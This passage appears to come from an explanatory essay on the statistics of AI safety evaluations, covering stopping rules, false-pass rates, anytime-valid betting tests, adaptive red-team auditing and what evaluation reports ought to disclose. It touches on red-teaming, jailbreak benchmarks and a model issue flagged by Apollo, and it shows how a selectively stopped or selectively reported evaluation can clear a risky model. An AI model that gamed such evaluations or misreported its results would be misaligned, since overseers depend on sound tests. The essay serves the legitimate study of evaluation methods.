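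Anthropic ran its own alignment assessment before the release and published the results. It also disclosed Apollo's warning, so this was not a hidden retry. But *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes Anthropic for not engaging Apollo again to test the final model. Repeating Apollo's tests would have been the most direct check on the repair, since those tests had already detected the problem.

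In the second case, a repair proved insufficient. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo told the school district that it had fixed the software, but the district then listed at least five more violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Carscoops reported that the company had updated all the affected cars by 17 November. In early December, Waymo announced a formal recall and said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

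Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued in January 2026 and the district's total reached 23. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

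The number of violations alone can't show whether the update lowered the failure rate, because the rate also depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The board is still investigating the cause, but the January case shows why a retest has to cover the whole system in use, because a test of the driving software alone could have recorded a pass when the car stopped.

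## Stopping rules for AI evaluations and what each guarantees

The evaluator in the running example stops if her first 100 tests are clean. Her rule guarantees neither a precise estimate nor a limit on how often she will clear a risky model. Researchers have proposed several stopping rules for AI evaluations that guarantee one or the other. UK AISI built its tool optstop to guarantee precision.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

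*Knowing When to Stop*, by Toby Pilditch, describes how optstop works. An evaluation usually sends each prompt to the model several times. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval (97% by default) for the score on each prompt, and another for the average over a task's prompts. It stops repeating a prompt once that prompt's interval is narrower than a chosen width, and ends the task once the task's interval is narrow enough. A fallback rule ends testing if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch cites the stopping rule principle to justify basing the decision to stop on the results.

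He tested optstop on nine evaluations, one for each combination of three kinds of score (pass or fail, an 11-point rating and a continuous score) and three levels of performance (low, medium and high). Each evaluation had about 2,000 trials, with ten responses to each of 200 prompts. Optstop ran in the background of the complete evaluation and recorded where it would have stopped, so the same responses gave both a full score and a score at the stopping point.

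Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The pooled difference between the full and shortened scores was +0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. The largest change in any one evaluation was only 0.022, so the average does not hide large changes in opposite directions.

A change of 0.022 is small for a benchmark score but large for the rate of a rare failure. If the tolerated failure rate is 1%, a stopping width of 0.05 is too wide, because the evaluation could stop with an interval from 0 to 4.9%. The pass-or-fail evaluation with the lowest score, about 5%, would have stopped after 318 trials. When Pilditch compared that evaluation's full and shortened scores prompt by prompt, the interval for the difference ran from −0.010 to +0.025, and the upper end is about half the score.

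### The safeguard near zero

Early stopping is especially risky when the score is close to zero, because the rare events that matter may not have happened yet. If the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 requires an interval narrower than 0.01.

In version (a) of the running example, with a uniform prior and no failures, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 tests and narrower than 0.01 after 348. The tool's numbers would differ because its statistical model is more complicated.

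The lowest score in the nine evaluations was about 5%, too high to test the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic pass-or-fail data. In one condition, the intended success rate was 1% and the actual rate in the data was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying the width by 10 or 50 instead used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials and made the estimate only slightly more accurate.

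That experiment switched the safeguard on for scores below 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, so if optstop compares this same estimate with the trigger, the default would have left the safeguard off and the test would have ended there. An evaluator who expects very rare failures has reason to raise the trigger.

The evaluator must also choose carefully what counts as a success. Pilditch designed the safeguard for capability tests, where a single success may show that a model can do something dangerous. He argues that rare failures matter less when a model can clearly do a task. But when a model reliably refuses harmful requests, its rare failures matter more. If a benchmark scores each refusal as a success, the score will be near 100%, where optstop's safeguard doesn't apply. To use the safeguard, the evaluator must score each harmful response as 1 and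 each refusal as 0.

### What the interval covers

In a simulation with fixed sample sizes, the tool's 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, they never contained it.

Pilditch attributes the 80% coverage partly to small samples and partly to the quantity the model estimates. The second reason seems to explain nearly all of the shortfall. The interval describes the average over the prompts in the test, but the simulation compared it with the average over the population those prompts came from. In this simulation, random variation in which prompts were drawn added as much variance as random variation in the ten responses to each prompt. An interval that allows only for the responses is too narrow by a factor of √2, so a nominal 94% interval should contain the population average about 82% of the time.

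An evaluator who sends the same prompts again can narrow the interval without learning anything about other prompts. If she wants to know how often the model fails on requests like those in the benchmark, and not just on the benchmark prompts, the interval is too narrow.

The lack of coverage at exactly zero is less worrying. To keep the calculation stable, optstop restricts the estimated rate for each prompt to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so the interval can never include zero. But the tool also can't confirm a failure rate below 0.25%, so the safe model in version (b), with a failure rate of 0.01%, would look at least 25 times worse than it is.

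Another limitation is that the priors for individual prompts shift towards the success rate observed so far. The proof that the stopping rule cancels requires a prior that doesn't depend on the data, and Pilditch accepts that it doesn't strictly apply to these priors. He replies that their influence fades quickly and that the estimate for the whole task uses a fixed prior. This seems right, because the prompt-level rule only determines how many responses to collect, based on recorded results, so it cancels from the task-level likelihood.

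### Precision and good news

Unlike the evaluator's rule, a precision rule would stop just as early if every test failed as if none did. But when it stops still depends on the results, because intervals are narrower for failure rates near 0 and 100% than for those in the middle. With a uniform prior and a target width of 0.05, it stops after 68 tests if none fails, but after about 680 if one in ten does. A precision rule therefore also tends to stop sooner on models that look safe.

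Neither rule requires a correction to the posterior, since both depend only on the recorded results. Stopping under the evaluator's rule also clears the model, whereas after optstop ends a test, someone still has to compare the interval with the tolerated failure rate. The interval's width doesn't measure how often that comparison clears a bad model.

### How often a bad model gets through

A false pass occurs when an evaluation clears a model whose failure rate is above the tolerated limit. For a limit of 1%, the table shows how often three stopping rules would clear a model with a failure rate of 1% or more.

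| Rule for clearing the model | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 2% | Failure rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 tests | 4.9% | 0.2% | practically zero |
| No failures in the first 100 tests | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| No failures in at least one of three batches of 100 | 75% | 35% | 1.8% |

The probability that a cleared model is risky differs from these figures because it also depends on how common risky models are. With the even mix in version (b), it is 27% under the second rule and 43% under the third.

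The table suggests that no stopping rule can clear a model after fewer than 299 clean tests and keep the same guarantee. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes 298 tests in a row with a probability just above 5%, so any rule that clears a model after 298 or fewer clean tests will clear this one more than 5% of the time. Kaur gets the same minimum for a fixed plan.

Checking a posterior after every test doesn't give the guarantee either. Suppose the evaluator starts with the uniform prior and clears the model as soon as the probability of a failure rate below 1% reaches 95%. She would clear it after 298 tests with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two or 772 with three. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of being cleared by test 298, a 7.6% chance by test 472 and a 10.8% chance by test 772. The chance keeps rising as she keeps testing.

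If an evaluator stops early on a good result, her posterior is still correct if her prior is, but a regulator might want the false-pass rate to stay below 5% no matter how often she checks the results.

### A test that allows any number of looks

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. Anytime-valid methods remain valid even then. Many of them treat a test as a series of bets, and an evaluator can carry out a simple version in a few steps.

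She starts with one unit of play money. Before each test she bets on the outcome, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%. Suppose she always bets everything on a clean result. A clean test then multiplies her money by 1 ÷ 0.99, and a failure leaves her with nothing. If the failure rate really is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (1 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0 = 1

so she can expect neither to gain nor to lose. If the rate is higher, she loses on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then says that her chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays or when she stops. She can therefore clear the model when she reaches 20 units, and her false-pass rate will be at most 5%.

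After n clean tests she has (1 ÷ 0.99)^n units, which first exceeds 20 at n = 299. The fixed plan also needs 299 tests, so checking after every test doesn't require any more. But it doesn't let her clear the model sooner either, and a single failure ends the game permanently.

Ville's inequality generalises Savage's 1/k bound, which held only on average over a range of failure rates. The betting test's 5% limit holds for each failure rate of 1% or more, including rates barely above 1%, and it needs no prior.

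### Choosing the bet

To have money left after a failure, the evaluator must bet only part of it on each test. If she bets as though the failure rate were q, a clean test multiplies her money by (1 − q) ÷ 0.99 and a failure multiplies it by q ÷ 0.01. She could also divide her money at the start among many values of q. Either way, the false-pass rate stays at or below 5% as long as every q is below 1%.

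| How she bets | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| On no failures at all | 299 | can never clear the model |
| On a failure rate of 0.01% | 302 | 765 |
| On a failure rate of 0.1% | 332 | 587 |
| Spread evenly over rates from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 |

For comparison, a fixed plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests. It needs all 473 even if nothing fails, because the evaluator has to choose the plan in advance.

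Spreading the money evenly works poorly here because half of it goes on failure rates above 0.5%, which clean tests favour only slightly over 1%. Betting on 0.1% is better whether there are no failures or one, and it needs only 33 more clean tests than betting everything.

KL divergence determines how fast a good bet makes money. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* says that, in the long run, the logarithm of the money grows per test by the divergence between the true distribution of results and the distribution under the hypothesis being tested. The evaluator needs that logarithm to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the true failure rate is 0.01% and she bets on that rate, each test adds 0.0095 nats on average, so she needs about 316 tests. At 0.1% she needs about 445, and at 0.5% about 1,900.

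The divergence here compares the model's actual behaviour with a specific claim about it, and has a target of 3.0 nats. AIPD compares two analyses of the same data and has no natural benchmark. In these figures, anytime-valid testing is slow for a model that is acceptable but close to the limit.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checks the false-pass guarantee by simulation. Its example is a team that watches a dashboard of an AI agent's reliability and stops when the numbers first look good. The paper simulated 8,000 agents on 500 tasks each, all with a success rate of exactly 80%, the limit for certification. Across six bet sizes, at most 4.71% of agents ever reached the threshold, against a permitted 5%.

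Ville's inequality limits how often an agent that is bad throughout will pass, but it doesn't cover an agent that gets worse after passing. In another run in the same paper, a simulated agent reached the threshold at task 14 and later failed 340 tasks in a row. A team that certified it at task 14 would have followed the rule.

### Valid bounds that ask for too much

A method can be anytime-valid and still be of little use for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether a model may answer a question. The system generates several answers, a checker marks each as valid or not, and the rule returns one of three results: the error rate is within the limit, it is above the limit, or there is not yet enough evidence to tell. The system declines to answer unless the result is that the error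 rate is within the limit.

The third verdict is a good idea for safety evaluations too, since it stops people from treating an inconclusive test as a pass. But by the formula Mohandas uses, showing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 32,300 answers without an error, 108 times as many as the betting test needs.

The formula builds on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for results as variable as coin tosses. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving the margin takes four times as many. The rule of three works because a run with no failures would be very unlikely if the failure rate were high, and halving its limit takes only twice as many tests. The difference would be smaller with limits of 10% or 20%, but at 1% it makes the general formula impractical.

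### Audits that look for weak spots

All these calculations concern an average failure rate over randomly drawn tests, whereas adaptive red-teamers search for the model's weaknesses. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a search can establish. In its experiments, a weakness is a group containing at least 5% of all inputs, on which the system's accuracy is below a chosen threshold.

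The auditor runs two betting tests side by side. In the first, the auditor bets against the claim that the system has no such weakness, and winning proves that a weakness exists. In the second, the auditor bets against the claim that the search will end up concentrating on a weakness, and winning means the system has passed this particular audit. The auditor sets a budget of observations for finding a weakness in advance.

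The first test can finish quickly. In an experiment based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. The second test cannot usefully finish before the budget runs out, because until then the auditor might still find a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that any anytime-valid test that passes a system before that point is no more likely to pass it when the search for a weakness is going to fail than when it is going to succeed.

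The evaluator's clean run has the same asymmetry. A single failure can be enough to stop the evaluation with a bad result, but she needs at least 299 tests to justify a good result at the 5% standard.

A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a weakness, because the plan rarely led them to it. The verdict was correct, since the systems had survived that audit, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people may take a pass as evidence of general robustness. They show that a pass certifies the whole system if the auditor is certain to find any weakness eventually and the budget is large enough.

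They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, so an average over random tests would have looked acceptable against the 83% threshold. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones without access to each case's category.

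### Choosing the next prompt

Evaluators can also run fewer tests by using early results to choose which prompt to try next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 95%. They keep a separate Beta posterior for each prompt's pass rate, and next test the prompt whose response should most reduce the uncertainty about that count.

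Their method has a fixed budget and no stopping rule, but the same cancellation proof applies. The choice of the next prompt depends only on recorded results, so it doesn't change the posterior. It does distort the raw share of failures across all responses, because uncertain prompts get more responses.

On two benchmarks for AI agents, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on average than testing every prompt equally. It brought no clear gain on JailbreakBench, where Kher and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests and used a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of the requests nearly every time, but confirming such a high refusal rate takes many responses. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be 95% sure that it is above 80%. At thresholds of 80% or less, the method saved 54% to 84%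 of the responses. Safety evaluations usually need the higher threshold, so the method is likely to save less in them.

The separate posteriors are useful even when they don't shorten the evaluation. On JailbreakBench, they gave a 90% probability that there was at least one harmful request that the model refused less than 2% of the time. Anyone who sent that request would almost always get a harmful answer, even though the average refusal rate looked good.

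Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine a method for choosing questions with an anytime-valid interval. They run a betting test against every possible value of the model's average score, and the interval consists of the values not yet rejected. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain the true score at every look simultaneously. As with optstop, an evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, but here the guarantee doesn't depend on a prior.

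Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative. In simulations with 500 questions, choosing questions at random was often competitive with this method and sometimes better. When a question has only a small chance of selection, an unexpected answer to it gets a large weight, so the bets must be small to keep the betting total from falling below zero. They conclude that no way of choosing questions is best for every benchmark. For an evaluator looking for rare failures without reliable predictions, random selection seems a sensible default.

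### What a report should disclose

Readers need to know how testing ended to work out what a clean run guarantees. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists details that developers might publish about red-teaming, such as which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. The list doesn't include the planned amount of testing or the reason for stopping.

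A report should give the planned number of tests, the planned looks and the result that would have cleared the model at each look. Readers need this information to calculate a false-pass rate, though not to calculate a posterior. An evaluator who uses a betting test doesn't have to plan her looks, but she must fix each bet before she sees the results it applies to. Suppose she instead waits for the results, then claims to have bet everything on clean results if the first 299 tests passed, and on a failure rate of 0.1% if they didn't. A model with a failure rate of 1% would then have a 5.8% chance of being cleared by test 587, already above the promised 5%.

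The report should also cover every run on the model and on closely related versions, including those the evaluator abandoned or discarded. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making evaluations cheaper and concludes that early stopping needs a valid sequential rule and complete logs. Logs matter even more when the evaluator chose prompts adaptively, because two models may then have been tested on different prompts. Readers need the number of responses and failures for each prompt, since the failure rate pooled across prompts can mislead.

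The report should give the reason for stopping, even when it seems trivial. A deadline set before testing began is harmless. If a manager ended testing because the launch was at risk, readers should ask whether the manager knew something about the model. The report should also include any private doubts that influenced the decision.

The report should state the prior and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. It should also give the raw counts so that readers who reject all of those priors can use their own.

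For the evaluator in the running example, all this fits in a short paragraph:

> We planned 300 independent tests, with one look after 100, and would clear the model at that look if none had failed. None had, so we stopped. We had done no earlier runs on this model or related versions, and nothing outside the results influenced the decision to stop. If risky models (1% failure rate) and safe ones (0.01%) are equally common, the probability that this one is risky is 27%. If between 20% and 90% of models are risky, that probability is between 8% and 77%. Our rule would clear a model with a 1% failure rate 37% of the time.
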